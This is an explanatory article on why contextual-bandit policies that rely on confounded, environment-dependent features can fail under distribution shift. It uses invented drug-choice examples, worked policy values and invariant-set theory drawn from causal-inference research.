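# Why contextual-bandit policies that exploit confounded features can fail when the environment shifts

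## What is a contextual bandit, and when is a feature confounded?

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. In each round, a decision maker sees information about the current case, picks one action from a fixed list and receives a numerical reward. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use the model to study how to choose advertisements, recommend news articles and personalise medical treatment. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, guided only by past winnings. In the contextual version, the gambler also sees some information before each choice.

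A decision rule learned from such data can do well where the data came from and badly elsewhere. One cause is a hidden variable that influences both a recorded feature and the reward. The feature then helps predict which action will be rewarded, but only because of the hidden variable, and that connection may differ from one hospital or country to the next. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this problem for contextual bandits.

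### The round, the policy and its value

Take a doctor who has two drugs for the same illness, an old one and a new one. (The example is invented, and so is the biology in it.) A patient comes in, the doctor reads the file and prescribes one of the drugs, and a few weeks later the doctor measures how well the patient has responded. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, divide a round of this kind into three steps:

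1. The context features X become known. Here they are the facts in the patient's file.
2. The decision maker chooses an action A, here one of the two drugs.
3. The reward R for that action arrives, here the measured response. The reward that the other action would have brought stays unknown.

The last step makes the problem harder than ordinary prediction. Someone who trains a program to recognise handwritten digits can give it the right answer for every example. The doctor learns how a patient did on the old drug but not how the same patient would have done on the new one, so no single record shows which prescription was right.

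In a bandit, the rounds also do not affect one another. The doctor makes one choice per patient, and today's prescription does not affect which patients come in tomorrow. Dudík and colleagues contrast this with dynamic treatment regimes in the medical literature, where a treatment changes the patient's later condition and therefore the later decisions.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each action a probability once the features are known. "Prescribe the new drug if the kidneys work poorly, otherwise the old one" is a policy, and it happens to leave nothing to chance. Tossing a coin for every patient is a policy too. The policy value is the expected reward when the policy chooses the actions. If x stands for a particular set of feature values and a for a particular action, the value is

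V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) E[R | x, a].

In words, this is the average response of patients with file x to drug a, weighted by how often the policy prescribes a to such patients and by how common such patients are. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) point out in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that if the policy may be any function of the features, the doctor can find the best policy by choosing, for each x, the drug with the larger conditional expected reward, E[R | x, a]. That choice doesn't depend on how common each kind of patient is.

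In medicine, trying out untested policies on patients is often too dangerous or too slow, so much of the research concerns offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of past records and cannot collect more. Each record holds the features of one case, the action someone took and the reward that followed. The logging policy is the rule used to choose those actions. For the doctor, the records are the hospital's archive and the logging policy is the prescribing habit of earlier colleagues.

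The simplest method is to estimate E[R | x, a] from the archive and prescribe whichever drug has the higher estimate. This method needs some variety in past prescriptions. If earlier colleagues never gave the new drug to patients with weak kidneys, the archive has no evidence of how such patients respond to it. Dudík and colleagues therefore make the standard assumption that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take in the same circumstances.

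The usual theory also assumes that future patients come from the same distribution as those in the archive, and that the probability of each response to a drug, given a patient's file, is the same for both groups. This may be reasonable within one hospital over a short period, but it is not guaranteed to hold when the policy is used in another country.

### Writing down the hidden variable

Now suppose that some patients carry a genetic variant that nobody tests for. Carriers respond better to the old drug, and everyone else responds better to the new one. The variant also raises the level of a blood marker, which the laboratory does measure. The marker has no effect on the response. The file also contains kidney function, which does affect the response because the kidneys clear the two drugs from the body at different speeds.

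A structural causal model puts a story like this into a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and some random noise. Saengkyongam and colleagues use four. Slightly simplified, with U for the genetic variant, they are:

- U := s(noise). Inheritance settles whether the patient carries the variant.
- X := h(U, noise). The variant and much else besides produce the readings in the file.
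- A := g(X, noise). Whoever prescribes does so on the basis of the file.
- R := f(X, U, A, noise). The response depends on the file, the variant and the drug.

X usually contains several features, and some may depend on others as long as the dependencies don't form a cycle. Unlike an ordinary equals sign, := means that the right side determines the left and not the reverse. A pill that lowered the blood marker would not remove the variant, and if the marker is not an input to f, the pill would not change the response to either drug. A regression of the response on the marker cannot represent this direction of dependence.

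The list suits bandits well because a policy takes up only one line of it. To work out what would happen under a new prescribing rule, we replace g and leave everything else unchanged.

The variant U appears in the assignments for both X and R, and no one has recorded it, so it is a hidden confounder. The blood marker is therefore a confounded feature, meaning one that shares an unrecorded cause with the reward. U does not appear in the assignment for A because the earlier colleagues did not know the variant either. If they had known it and used it to choose the drug, the drug and the response would also have shared a hidden cause, which is a different problem that Liao and colleagues set out to solve.

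Saengkyongam and colleagues point to a real counterpart of the doctor's problem, dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The action is the dose, the features are facts about the patient, and genetic factors influence how much a patient needs. The parallel is imperfect because the warfarin records include two important genetic factors, which the researchers had to delete to create an experiment with a hidden confounder.

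### What changes from place to place

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a country or a period of time, with its own joint distribution of features and hidden variables. In the framework of Saengkyongam and colleagues, an environment e can change the assignments for X and U, so that s and h become sₑ and hₑ, but it can't change f. Two patients with the same variant, file and drug therefore have the same prospects, even in different environments.

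This restriction is substantial. It excludes, for example, a second hospital that buys a weaker preparation of the new drug or scores the response on another scale. But some such restriction is unavoidable, because if the assignment for the reward could change arbitrarily, we could not use an archive from one place to learn about any other.

One might expect a fixed f to be enough. If the response obeys the same law everywhere, why should a policy learned in one hospital go wrong in the next? The answer is that the doctor never sees all the inputs to f. Let m(x, u, a) be the expected response of a patient with file x and variant status u to drug a. This function is the same in every environment. What the doctor can estimate from the archive is something else, namely the average of m over the patients who share a file:

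Eᵉ[R | x, a] = Σᵤ Pᵉ(u | x) · m(x, u, a).

The weights Pᵉ(u | x) are the shares of carriers and non-carriers among patients with file x in environment e. By Bayes' rule, they are proportional to Pᵉ(x | u) · Pᵉ(u). The assignment for X determines Pᵉ(x | u), and the assignment for U determines Pᵉ(u). Only these two assignments can change between environments, so the weights can differ too.

In the doctor's own hospital, a high marker reading usually means that the patient is a carrier, so the archive shows that patients with high readings do well on the old drug. In a region where people eat differently, their diet might stop the variant from raising the marker, and a high reading would no longer indicate a carrier. A smaller share of the patients with high readings would then be carriers, so their average response to the old drug would be lower, even though neither the drug nor the way each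 patient's body handles it had changed. If the variant lowered the marker in that region, high readings would mostly belong to the patients whom the old drug suits least, and a doctor who followed the archive could do worse than one who ignored the marker.

The weights Pᵉ(u | x) do not depend on the drug because prescribers choose it using only the file. Among patients with identical files, those who got the old drug are therefore as likely to be carriers as those who got the new one. If the laboratory tested for the variant, the sum would disappear and the doctor would estimate m directly, which is the same everywhere.

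Liao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a new setting can differ from the old. If only the mix of patients changes and E[R | x, a] stays the same, the best policy also stays the same, although the archive may contain too few patients of a kind that is common in the new setting. If E[R | x, a] itself changes, the best policy may change too. A hidden confounder can cause this second kind of change even when the settings seem to differ only in their mix of patients. A policy can then fail even on kinds of patient already in the archive. This can happen in the model of Saengkyongam and colleagues, which assumes that every combination of feature values can occur in every environment.

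### Confounded is not the same as unstable

It would be too quick to conclude that confounded features are the ones to avoid. Compare three entries in the doctor's file.

Kidney function causes the reward, in the sense that it is an input to f. Patients in the second region may have much weaker kidneys on average. If kidney function is unrelated to the variant, this difference doesn't invalidate what the doctor has learned about kidneys, because a patient with a given kidney function still responds the same way on average.

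Suppose the file also records the shape of the patient's earlobes, which the variant influences. Earlobe shape has no effect on how anyone responds to a drug, but it is confounded with the response because the variant affects both. If, in every region, the variant is equally common and affects earlobes in the same way, then a given shape indicates a carrier with the same probability everywhere, and the doctor can use it at home and abroad. Saengkyongam and colleagues include a harmless feature like this in one of their causal diagrams.

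The blood marker is also confounded, but it is an unstable feature because its link to the variant depends on the environment. What the doctor has learned about the marker no longer applies in the region with the other diet.

The earlobe example shows why "spurious correlation" needs a careful definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) note that in statistics the term means a non-causal association, whether it arises by chance or from a third variable. One of their examples is the correlation between the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. It is spurious because the phase of the moon drives both, but it is dependable enough to be useful for prediction. Usage in machine learning is looser. In the papers Bell and Wang reviewed, researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, carried over to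 new data, would be relied on by a human, or did social harm. Confounded features in a bandit call for a narrower definition than any of these. Here, a spurious correlation is a real association between a feature and the reward, not a fluke of a small sample, that does not come from the feature's own effect on the reward. The earlobes and the marker are equally spurious by this definition, but only the marker is a danger in a new environment.

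A feature's link to the hidden confounder can change even when the correlation between them stays the same. If the laboratory in the second region adds a constant to every marker reading, the marker tracks the variant as closely as before, but a given reading no longer implies the same probability of carrying the variant. A policy that uses a cut-off learned in the first hospital will therefore misclassify patients. Even if the marker also affected the response directly, E[R | x, a] would still change between regions because the marker's link to the variant changes.

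An unstable feature is formally called "strongly non-d-invariant", and under the assumptions of Saengkyongam and colleagues, it can be identified with a simple test on a causal diagram. Each variable in the diagram has an arrow into it from everything that appears in its assignment, and a node for the environment has an arrow into each variable whose assignment changes between environments. A feature is unstable if the environment has an arrow into it and a hidden variable influences both it and the reward. Any feature that can be reached by following the arrows from such a feature is also unstable. For example, if the hospital's software computes a risk score from the blood marker and prints it in the file, the score is unstable too, even if every hospital runs the same software. A doctor who ignored the marker but trusted the score would have the same problem.

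## How does a policy that pays in training become harmful elsewhere?

The doctor's blood marker can mislead in a region with a different diet. How much reward the doctor loses depends on how much the marker's link to the variant has changed and on what other information the patient's file contains. We can work out this loss exactly in two small models. The numbers are invented, and we calculate every policy value from the stated assumptions, as if the archive held an unlimited number of patients.

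### A marker that is right nine times in ten

Suppose half of the patients in every region carry the genetic variant. Let U be 1 for carriers and 0 for non-carriers. Number the old drug 1 and the new drug 0, and let the reward be 1 if the drug's number equals U and 0 otherwise. Carriers then do well only on the old drug, and non-carriers only on the new one.

The doctor cannot see U but has two clues to it. X1 is the blood marker, coded 1 for high and 0 for low, and it equals U with probability q, which differs between regions. X2 is earlobe shape, also coded 0 or 1, and it equals U with probability 0.75 in every region. The two clues are independent among carriers and also among non-carriers, so a misleading marker doesn't change the chance that earlobe shape is misleading too.

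In the doctor's own hospital, q is 0.9, so both clues are right for 0.9 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 675 out of 1,000 patients. The same method gives the other entries below, including those for a region where the variant lowers the marker and q is 0.1.

| Patients out of 1,000 | Home hospital, q = 0.9 | Second region, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | 675 | 75 |
| Only the marker right | 225 | 25 |
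| Only the earlobes right | 75 | 675 |
| Both clues wrong | 25 | 225 |

At home the clues agree for 700 patients, and they are right for 675 of these, so the doctor should prescribe the drug they indicate. The clues disagree for the other 300 patients. The marker is right for 225 of those and the earlobes for 75, so the doctor should follow the marker. The best policy is therefore to follow the marker for every patient, and the earlobes never change a decision. This policy has a value of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for following the earlobes alone and 0.5 for giving everybody the same drug.

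In the second region, the same policy scores 0.1 because most high readings there come from non-carriers. This sign flip means that a reading that favoured the old drug in training now counts against it. The earlobe policy still scores 0.75, and always giving the same drug still scores 0.5.

In the second region, one clue does not serve as a check on the other. The two clues agree for 300 patients there, and both are wrong for 225 of them. The drug they indicate is therefore right for 25 per cent of these patients, compared with 96 per cent of patients whose clues agreed in the home region.

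The marker policy's loss in the second region is also much larger than its gain in the training region. It differs from the earlobe policy only for patients whose clues disagree. In the training region, 300 of every 1,000 patients have clues that disagree, and the marker policy produces 150 more successful treatments than the earlobe policy. In the second region, 700 of every 1,000 do, and it produces 650 fewer. The reversal makes disagreements more common and makes the marker far more likely to be wrong when they occur.

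### Three thresholds

In this example, an unstable feature does damage only if it was the better clue in training. When the two clues disagree, the chance that the marker is right is proportional to 0.25q, and the chance that the earlobes are right is proportional to 0.75(1 − q), so the marker is the better clue exactly when q is above 0.75. If the home hospital had q = 0.7, the best policy would follow the earlobes, and no change in the marker abroad could hurt it.

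A policy that follows the marker has value q in any region. Below q = 0.75, it does worse than a policy that uses only the earlobes. Below q = 0.5, it does worse than a policy that ignores the file and gives everyone the same drug.

Between those two values, the marker still indicates the right drug more often than not. At q = 0.6, for example, a high reading is still evidence for the old drug, as it was at home. But the doctor loses 0.15 per patient compared with using the earlobes, and a search for reversed associations would not detect this loss.

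However, a policy that follows the marker can still be the best available after the link changes. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a predictor that uses a spurious feature has extra error once the feature's relation to the outcome changes. This is right when the error measures the accuracy of stated probabilities, because a doctor who still claims 90 per cent certainty at q = 0.8 is overconfident. But a policy only has to pick a drug, and at q = 0.8 following the marker is still the best anyone can do with these two clues.

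### The same numbers with handwritten digits

The binary example leaves out one difficulty of real bandit problems, where the outcome of one action usually doesn't show what the others would have done. In the example, exactly one of the two drugs works for each patient, so if the old drug failed, the new one would have worked. We can therefore infer the right drug for every patient in the archive, and learning the policy amounts to learning to predict U.

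Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ran an experiment of almost exactly this form as a prediction task. They labelled images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 as 0 and images of 5 to 9 as 1. They then switched a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape indicated the final label only 75 per cent of the time, and coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label for 80 per cent of the images in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but for only 10 per cent in the test environment. The label corresponds to U, colour to the marker and shape to the earlobes.

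Arjovsky and colleagues trained a neural network in the ordinary way, by minimising its errors on the training images. Its accuracy was 87.4 per cent in training but 17.1 per cent in the test environment, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0 per cent in the test, close to the maximum of 75 per cent possible with the switched labels.

By the arithmetic of the previous example, a rule based only on colour would score 85 per cent in training and 10 per cent in the test. The network scored somewhat higher in the test, so it must have made some use of shape, but it relied mainly on colour. The researchers created the reversal deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that such reversals are common. It does show that an ordinary learning method, working from raw pixels, finds the same policy as the calculation and fails in the same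 way.

### The reversal with continuous features

Saengkyongam and colleagues introduce the problem with a model in which the features and the reward are continuous:

- U := noise
- X1 := γU + noise
- X2 := α + noise
- R := β1·X2 + U + noise for action 0, and β2·X2 − U + noise for action 1

In the doctor's terms, U is now a genetic score instead of a single variant. X1 is still the blood marker, but X2 is now kidney function. Action 0 is the drug that suits patients with a high score, and action 1 is the drug that suits patients with a low one. γ is how much the marker rises per unit of the score, and α is average kidney function. Both can differ between regions, but β1 and β2, the effects of kidney function under each drug, are the same everywhere. As before, kidney function is unrelated to U.

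γ is 1 in the training environment and −1 in the test environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues explain why this change makes a policy learned in training harmful, but they do not calculate the policy's value. To calculate it, we assume that all the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, as in their simulations.

The doctor needs an estimate of U from the marker. When two variables are jointly normal with mean 0, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line through the origin, and its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the variable we observe. The covariance of U and X1 is γ. The variance of X1 is γ² from the score plus 1 from the noise. Hence

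E[U | X1] = γX1 / (1 + γ²).

In training, this estimate is X1/2, because on average only half of an unusual reading reflects the genetic score and the rest is noise. Kidney function provides no information about U, so the estimate doesn't include it.

The best policy chooses action 0 when its expected reward is the higher one, that is, when

β1·X2 + E[U | X1] > β2·X2 − E[U | X1],

or, after moving everything to the left,

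(β1 − β2)·X2 + 2γX1 / (1 + γ²) > 0.

With γ = 1, the policy chooses action 0 when (β1 − β2)·X2 + X1 is positive. This rule uses both features, whereas in the binary example the more predictive feature alone decided every case. The marker gets some weight whenever γ is nonzero.

Take first the case where β1 = β2 and α = 0. Kidney function then shifts the reward of both drugs by the same amount and does not help to choose between them. The learned policy is simply "action 0 if the marker is above 0, otherwise action 1". The kidney term averages out to 0, so the policy value is the average of U over patients who get action 0 and of −U over patients who get action 1. In training E[U | X1] is X1/2, so the value is half the average size of X1, ignoring its sign. For a normal variable with mean 0, that average is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times the standard deviation, which for X1 is √2. The result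 is

½ × √2 × 0.798 = 0.564.

In the test environment, E[U | X1] is −X1/2 and the same policy earns −0.564. Giving every patient the same drug, whichever drug it is, earns 0 in both environments. Reading the patient's file therefore improves the doctor's results in training but worsens them in the test environment.

The symmetry holds for every policy when α = 0. The features then have the same distribution in both environments, because γU + noise has variance 2 whether γ is 1 or −1, and only the sign of E[U | X1] changes. A cautious doctor who consulted the marker only when the reading was extreme would gain less than 0.564 at home and lose the same smaller amount abroad. Because the distributions match, nobody could detect the reversal by comparing marker readings from the two regions. Under the distinction that Liao and colleagues draw, the mix of patients stays the same and only the expected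 reward for a given file and drug changes.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes a general argument of the same kind for prediction. In a task with two possible labels, where the only usable information comes through a spurious correlation, a predictor that must not depend on that correlation can only give the same answer every time. Suppose another predictor does better than this constant one in some environment. Taking only the combinations of label and spurious variable for which it does better, and switching the label in each, gives a new environment in which it does worse than the constant predictor. A harmful environment therefore exists for every predictor that benefits from the correlation, though the argument does not establish how likely anyone is to encounter one.

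### How a reversal can arise in genetics

Genetics has a real example of something very similar to a complete reversal. Many genetic studies look for associations between a trait, such as a disease, and markers, which are positions in the genome that a laboratory has read. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* (GWAS stands for genome-wide association study) explains that a marker strongly associated with a trait often has no effect on it. Instead, the marker is correlated with a nearby position that does affect the trait, which the laboratory may not have read. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. If it differs between groups of people, the estimated effect of the marker differs too, even if the causal position has the same effect in everyone.

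This is the relation between X1 and U in the doctor's problem. Lin, Vance and colleagues (2007), in *No Gene Is an Island*, noted that more and more studies were confirming earlier associations between a marker and a disease, but with the opposite version of the marker carrying the risk. They called this the flip-flop phenomenon and used theoretical models to examine whether varying correlations between genetic positions could contribute to it. Zaykin and Shibata (2008), in *Genetic Flip-Flop without an Accompanying Change in Linkage Disequilibrium*, accept that a change in the correlation can reverse an association, but show that a reversal can also occur without one. A flip between two published studies therefore doesn't prove that the link to a hidden cause has changed. The genetic work also concerns estimated associations rather than the failure of a deployed policy.

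### A weaker link already costs reward

When β1 = β2, the marker is the only feature that helps the doctor choose a drug, so using it does no harm as long as its link to U stays positive. When another feature is also useful, using the marker can do harm even if that link stays positive.

Let β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α = 0. Apart from noise, the reward is now X2 + U for action 0 and −(X2 + U) for action 1. Good kidneys and a high genetic score both favour action 0. The policy learned at γ = 1 chooses action 0 when T = X2 + X1/2 is positive.

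Let g be the value of γ in the new environment. (This g is a number, unrelated to the causal model's g, which was the assignment for the action.) Write S for X2 + U. The policy's average reward is S when T is positive and −S when T is negative, so its value is E[sign(T)·S]. Since S and T are jointly normal with mean 0, this equals √(2/π)·Cov(S, T)/sd(T), where sd(T) is the standard deviation of T.

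Kidney function appears in both S and T and contributes 1 to the covariance. The genetic score appears in S with weight 1 and in T with weight g/2, so it contributes g/2. The variance of T is 1 from kidney function plus (g² + 1)/4 from half the marker. The value of the learned policy is therefore

V(g) = √(2/π) · (1 + g/2) / √(1 + (g² + 1)/4).

A policy that uses kidney function alone chooses action 0 when X2 is positive. It earns the average absolute value of X2, which is 0.798 for every g. The best policy for the new environment combines X2 with the correct estimate of U, gX1/(1 + g²), and has a value of √(2/π) · √(1 + g²/(1 + g²)).

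| g in the new environment | Policy learned at γ = 1 | Policy using X2 alone | Best policy for that environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.798 | 0.977 |
| 0.25 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.821 |
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| −1 | 0.326 | 0.798 | 0.977 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.798 | 1.070 |
| −3 | −0.213 | 0.798 | 1.100 |

At g = 0 the marker is pure noise, neither positively nor negatively related to the score. The learned policy still earns 0.084 less than the policy that leaves the marker out, because it gives the marker the weight that was appropriate in training. For about one patient in seven, a random marker reading overrides the choice based on kidney function.

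The learned policy and the X2 policy do equally well when (1 + g/2)² = 1 + (g² + 1)/4. Expanding the left side to 1 + g + g²/4 and cancelling the g² terms gives g = 0.25. The marker therefore stops being worth using once its coefficient has fallen to a quarter of its training value, even though the link is still positive.

A clue with a weak but genuine link to U can do harm because a doctor who uses the marker makes worse use of the kidney reading. We can split the policy value into the part that comes from X2 and the part that comes from U. When g is 1, following T gains 0.651 from kidney function, which is 0.146 less than a doctor would get by looking only at the kidneys. It also gains 0.326 from the genetic score, for a net gain of 0.179. When g is −1, the loss on the kidney side is still 0.146, and the doctor loses another 0.326 on the genetic score, for a net loss of 0.472. The loss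 from a reversed link is therefore more than twice the original net gain. If the link keeps its direction but is too weak, the gain from the genetic score doesn't make up for the loss on the kidney side.

A change in the link can also raise the reward. At g = 2 the learned policy earns 1.064, more than in training, because the marker reflects the genetic score more clearly. The doctor doesn't weigh the marker quite correctly there, but the best possible policy would earn only 0.007 more.

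### Harmful compared with what?

At g = −1 the learned policy earns 0.326 per patient. Whether this is harmful depends on the alternative. Giving every patient the same drug would earn 0, so the policy is an improvement for a hospital that would otherwise do that. A doctor who could have used kidney function alone loses 0.472 per patient by following the policy instead. The policy also earns 0.651 less than the best policy for the new environment, which uses the marker in the opposite direction.

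Saengkyongam and colleagues write that the learned policy becomes harmful in the test environment, but they don't fix β1 and β2. If β1 = β2, the policy does worse there than even a fixed drug. If β1 = 1 and β2 = −1, it does worse than a policy that ignores the marker and worse than the best policy for that environment, but it does worse than a fixed drug only when g is below −2, because kidney function still provides useful information while the marker is misleading.

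The three comparisons suit different purposes:

- **A fixed action** is the natural comparison when the alternative to a learned policy is to treat everyone alike. Saengkyongam and colleagues use it for one of their guarantees: under their assumptions, the best invariant policy never earns less than the best fixed action in any environment.
- **The same kind of policy without the feature** is the comparison for someone who must decide whether to include the marker at all. The break-even points q = 0.75 and g = 0.25 belong to it.
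- **The best policy for the new environment** is the most demanding comparison. Liao and colleagues call the shortfall suboptimality, and it is also known as regret.

Even a sensible policy can look bad when judged by regret. The policy that uses kidney function alone has a regret of 0.179 both at g = −1 and at home. Its score stays at 0.798 because it ignores a clue, but that clue is informative in both places. Using the clue requires knowing which way the link runs, and a doctor with records only from home does not know this about the new region. In the continuous example, even a small change in g produces regret because the learned policy matches the best one only at g = 1, whereas in the binary example the learned policy remains the best one for every q above 0.75.

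Saengkyongam and colleagues compared the regret of two policies in simulations, one using only X2 and the other using both features. The policies learned from 10,000 records drawn from either two or six training environments, using a version of the same model with a list of possible actions. They were then tested in unseen environments with other values of γ and α. The X2 policy's regret stayed bounded however far the new environment was from the training ones, while the regret of the policy using both features was not bounded and could be much higher in distant environments. Because the researchers specified in advance which feature was safe and generated the data from the model their theory assumes, the simulations check the theory but don't establish whether real environments behave this way.

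In the worked example with α = 0, regret is bounded because the average reward cannot exceed 1.128, even for a doctor who knew U, or fall below −1.128, even for the worst possible policy. The simulations also varied α, the average of X2, which removes this bound. If kidney function strongly favours one drug for nearly everyone, choosing the other drug greatly reduces the reward. A marker whose readings are large enough to outweigh kidney function in the policy's choice will then cause many such mistakes.

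The three comparisons do not show whether the doctor should use the marker when the new environment is unknown. Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that uses an unstable feature can be better in every environment if the environments are similar enough. In the continuous example, this holds as long as g stays above 0.25. If the doctor instead expects either the same link as at home or its exact reversal, using the marker gains 0.179 in the first case and loses 0.472 in the second. Leaving it out then gives the higher expected reward once the chance of a reversal exceeds about 27.5 per cent. With the binary clues, the gain is 0.15 and the loss is 0.65, so the threshold is about 19 per cent.

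## Which features are safe to use, and what does that guarantee?

A doctor who cannot tell how the marker's link to the variant will change in a new region can still look for features whose meaning will stay the same. A causal diagram that shows which variables influence which, and which of them the region affects, is enough for this search. The doctor does not need to know how strong the influences are.

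### Following paths through the diagram

Take the model with the genetic score again. U is the score, X1 the blood marker, X2 kidney function, A the drug, R the response and e the environment. The arrows are:

- e → X1 and e → X2, because the region changes both the marker's link to the score and average kidney function
- U → X1 and U → R, because the score influences the marker and the response
- X2 → R and A → R, because kidney function and the drug influence the response
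- X1 → A and X2 → A, because the doctor reads both features before prescribing

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Paths can run against the arrows because one variable can be evidence about another without causing it. For example, a high marker reading is evidence of a high score even though the marker doesn't produce the score. If some path between the region e and the response R is open, knowing e can help predict R.

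Using a feature means conditioning on it, or comparing only patients who have the same value for that feature. Conditioning can close or open a path, and two rules determine which happens.

**Conditioning on a middle link or a common cause closes a path.** Kidney function is the middle link in e → X2 → R. Patients in one region may respond worse because their kidneys are weaker, but among patients with the same kidney function, this path no longer makes responses differ between regions. The score is the common cause in X1 ← U → R. It makes the marker and the response vary together, and that association would vanish among patients with the same score.

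**Conditioning on a common effect opens a path.** The marker is a common effect in e → X1 ← U, so the path is closed there without conditioning. In the example with two clues, half the patients in each region carried the variant, so region alone did not help predict the variant. But among patients with a high marker, 90 per cent were carriers at home and 10 per cent in the second region, so region strongly predicts the variant once the doctor has read the marker. Conditioning on something the marker influences, such as a risk score computed from it, also opens the path.

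A path is closed if any point on it is closed. A set of features d-separates two variables if it closes every path between them. In a structural causal model, d-separated variables are statistically independent among cases with the same values of those features.

Now follow e → X1 ← U → R from left to right. The path could be closed at U, but nobody has recorded the score, so the doctor cannot condition on it. That leaves X1. If the policy ignores the marker, the path is closed, and if the policy uses it, the path is open. Kidney function doesn't lie on this path, so using X2 makes no difference to it. Using X2 does close e → X2 → R, however. The two paths together settle the matter for all four possible sets of features:

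| Features used | e → X1 ← U → R | e → X2 → R | Does the region still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | closed | open | yes |
| X1 | open | open | yes |
| X2 | closed | closed | no |
| X1 and X2 | open | closed | yes |

### What makes a set invariant

The table leaves out the paths that run through the drug. Because of these paths, Saengkyongam and colleagues begin their formal definition by deleting the arrows into A from every feature outside the set S. They then call S invariant (in full, "d-invariant") if its features d-separate the environment from the reward in the remaining diagram.

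The example with two clues shows why the deletion comes first. If doctors in both regions prescribe by the marker, treatment succeeds for 90 per cent of patients with any given earlobe shape at home and 10 per cent in the second region. This difference comes entirely from the path e → X1 → A → R, which exists only because the doctors are using the marker, but it makes earlobe shape look like a feature whose meaning changes. If the doctors prescribed by earlobe shape instead, treatment would succeed for 75 per cent of patients with each shape in both regions.

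The definition therefore concerns policies that use only the features in S. If S is invariant, any such policy is called an invariant policy, and under it the reward has the same distribution in every environment, given the features in S. Finding the same distribution in every environment does not guarantee that S is invariant, because effects along two open paths can cancel. Finding invariant sets from data therefore requires assuming that no such cancellation occurs.

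A similar test appears in research on transportability, which studies when a causal finding from one population holds in another. Liao and colleagues use S-admissible sets, which are defined by deleting all the arrows into the action and then testing for d-separation. For the features of a contextual bandit, the two tests agree, because any path that enters the action from a feature in the set is already closed at that feature, whether or not the arrow is deleted.

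An invariant set can include features that do not cause the reward. In a larger diagram, Saengkyongam and colleagues add a feature X3 with an arrow from U. X3 is confounded, like the earlobes, but it has no arrow from the environment, so conditioning on it does not make the environment and U dependent. Both {X2} and {X2, X3} are invariant, while no set containing X1 is.

Leaving out such a feature can substantially reduce the reward. In the continuous example with β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α = 0, let X3 be an earlobe measurement equal to U plus noise of variance 1. A policy that uses kidney function and earlobes gets an average reward of √(2/π) × √1.5 = 0.977 per patient in every region, the same as the policy based on kidney function and the marker got at home. A home doctor who used all three features would get 1.030. Giving up the marker therefore lowers the reward by only 0.053 per patient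 when the earlobe measurement is available, compared with 0.179 when it isn't.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) make a similar point about prediction in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. They study a contest in which one side publishes a prediction rule and the other reacts to it. For example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's colour and safety equipment, and customers change one or the other to get a cheaper quote. A cautious insurer might use only the causes of claims. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of goal on the customers' side, a larger invariant set called the stable blanket does at least as well as the causes alone. This set can include effects of the outcome, provided the customers cannot tamper with them.

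### Which features to cross out

Whether some features are safe depends on which other features are used with them. Kidney function forms an invariant set by itself, but not together with the marker. An unstable feature, by definition, does not belong to any invariant set.

The graphical test from the first section follows from the rule about common effects. If the diagram contains the path e → X1 ← U → R, conditioning on X1, or on anything X1 influences, opens it. The only other variable between e and R on this path is U, which the doctor doesn't observe, so no additional feature can close it again.

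The test also requires that the hidden variable influence the feature by a route that does not pass through another recorded feature. For example, the genetic score might alter an enzyme that, together with diet, sets the marker, and the laboratory might measure both the enzyme and the marker. The path is then e → marker ← enzyme ← U → R, and a doctor who uses the enzyme level closes it there. The marker does no harm in this case, but it doesn't help either, because it adds no information about the score beyond what the enzyme level provides.

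Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if some invariant set exists and every hidden variable acts directly on the reward, removing all the unstable features leaves an invariant set that contains every other invariant set. A doctor with a reliable diagram therefore doesn't have to search through combinations of features.

Dropping more features than that is risky. Suppose a doctor also distrusts kidney function, because its average differs between regions, and so uses no features at all. With β1 = 1 and β2 = −1 as before, let average kidney function α be 2 in the home region. Giving everyone drug 0 then yields an average reward of 2 per patient there, but −2 in a region where α is −2. A doctor who uses each patient's kidney function gets an average reward of 2.017 in both regions. Because kidney function changes between regions and affects the response, the policy has to include it.

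Sometimes no feature needs to be excluded. If the laboratory recorded the score, or if the region affected no confounded feature, all the features in the file could form an invariant set. Saengkyongam and colleagues show that the usual method, which learns a policy from the merged data of all training environments using every feature, then also gives the best possible worst-case performance. With unlimited data, a single training environment would be enough.

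### When no set is safe

Two ordinary situations leave the doctor with no invariant set.

In one, the region changes how common the variant is. The path e → U → R then passes only through U, which the doctor cannot condition on. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients in a third region are carriers instead of 50 per cent, while earlobe shape still matches the variant three times in four. Out of 1,000 patients, 75 carriers and 225 non-carriers now have the carrier's earlobe shape. A patient with that shape is therefore a carrier with probability 0.25, compared with 0.75 at home. A doctor who keeps prescribing by earlobe shape succeeds with 75 per cent of patients, but giving everyone the new drug would succeed with 90 per cent.

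The framework of Saengkyongam and colleagues allows such a change, but they prove that no invariant set exists when the environment directly affects a hidden variable that influences the reward. This is a serious restriction for medicine, where populations often differ in ways that nobody has measured.

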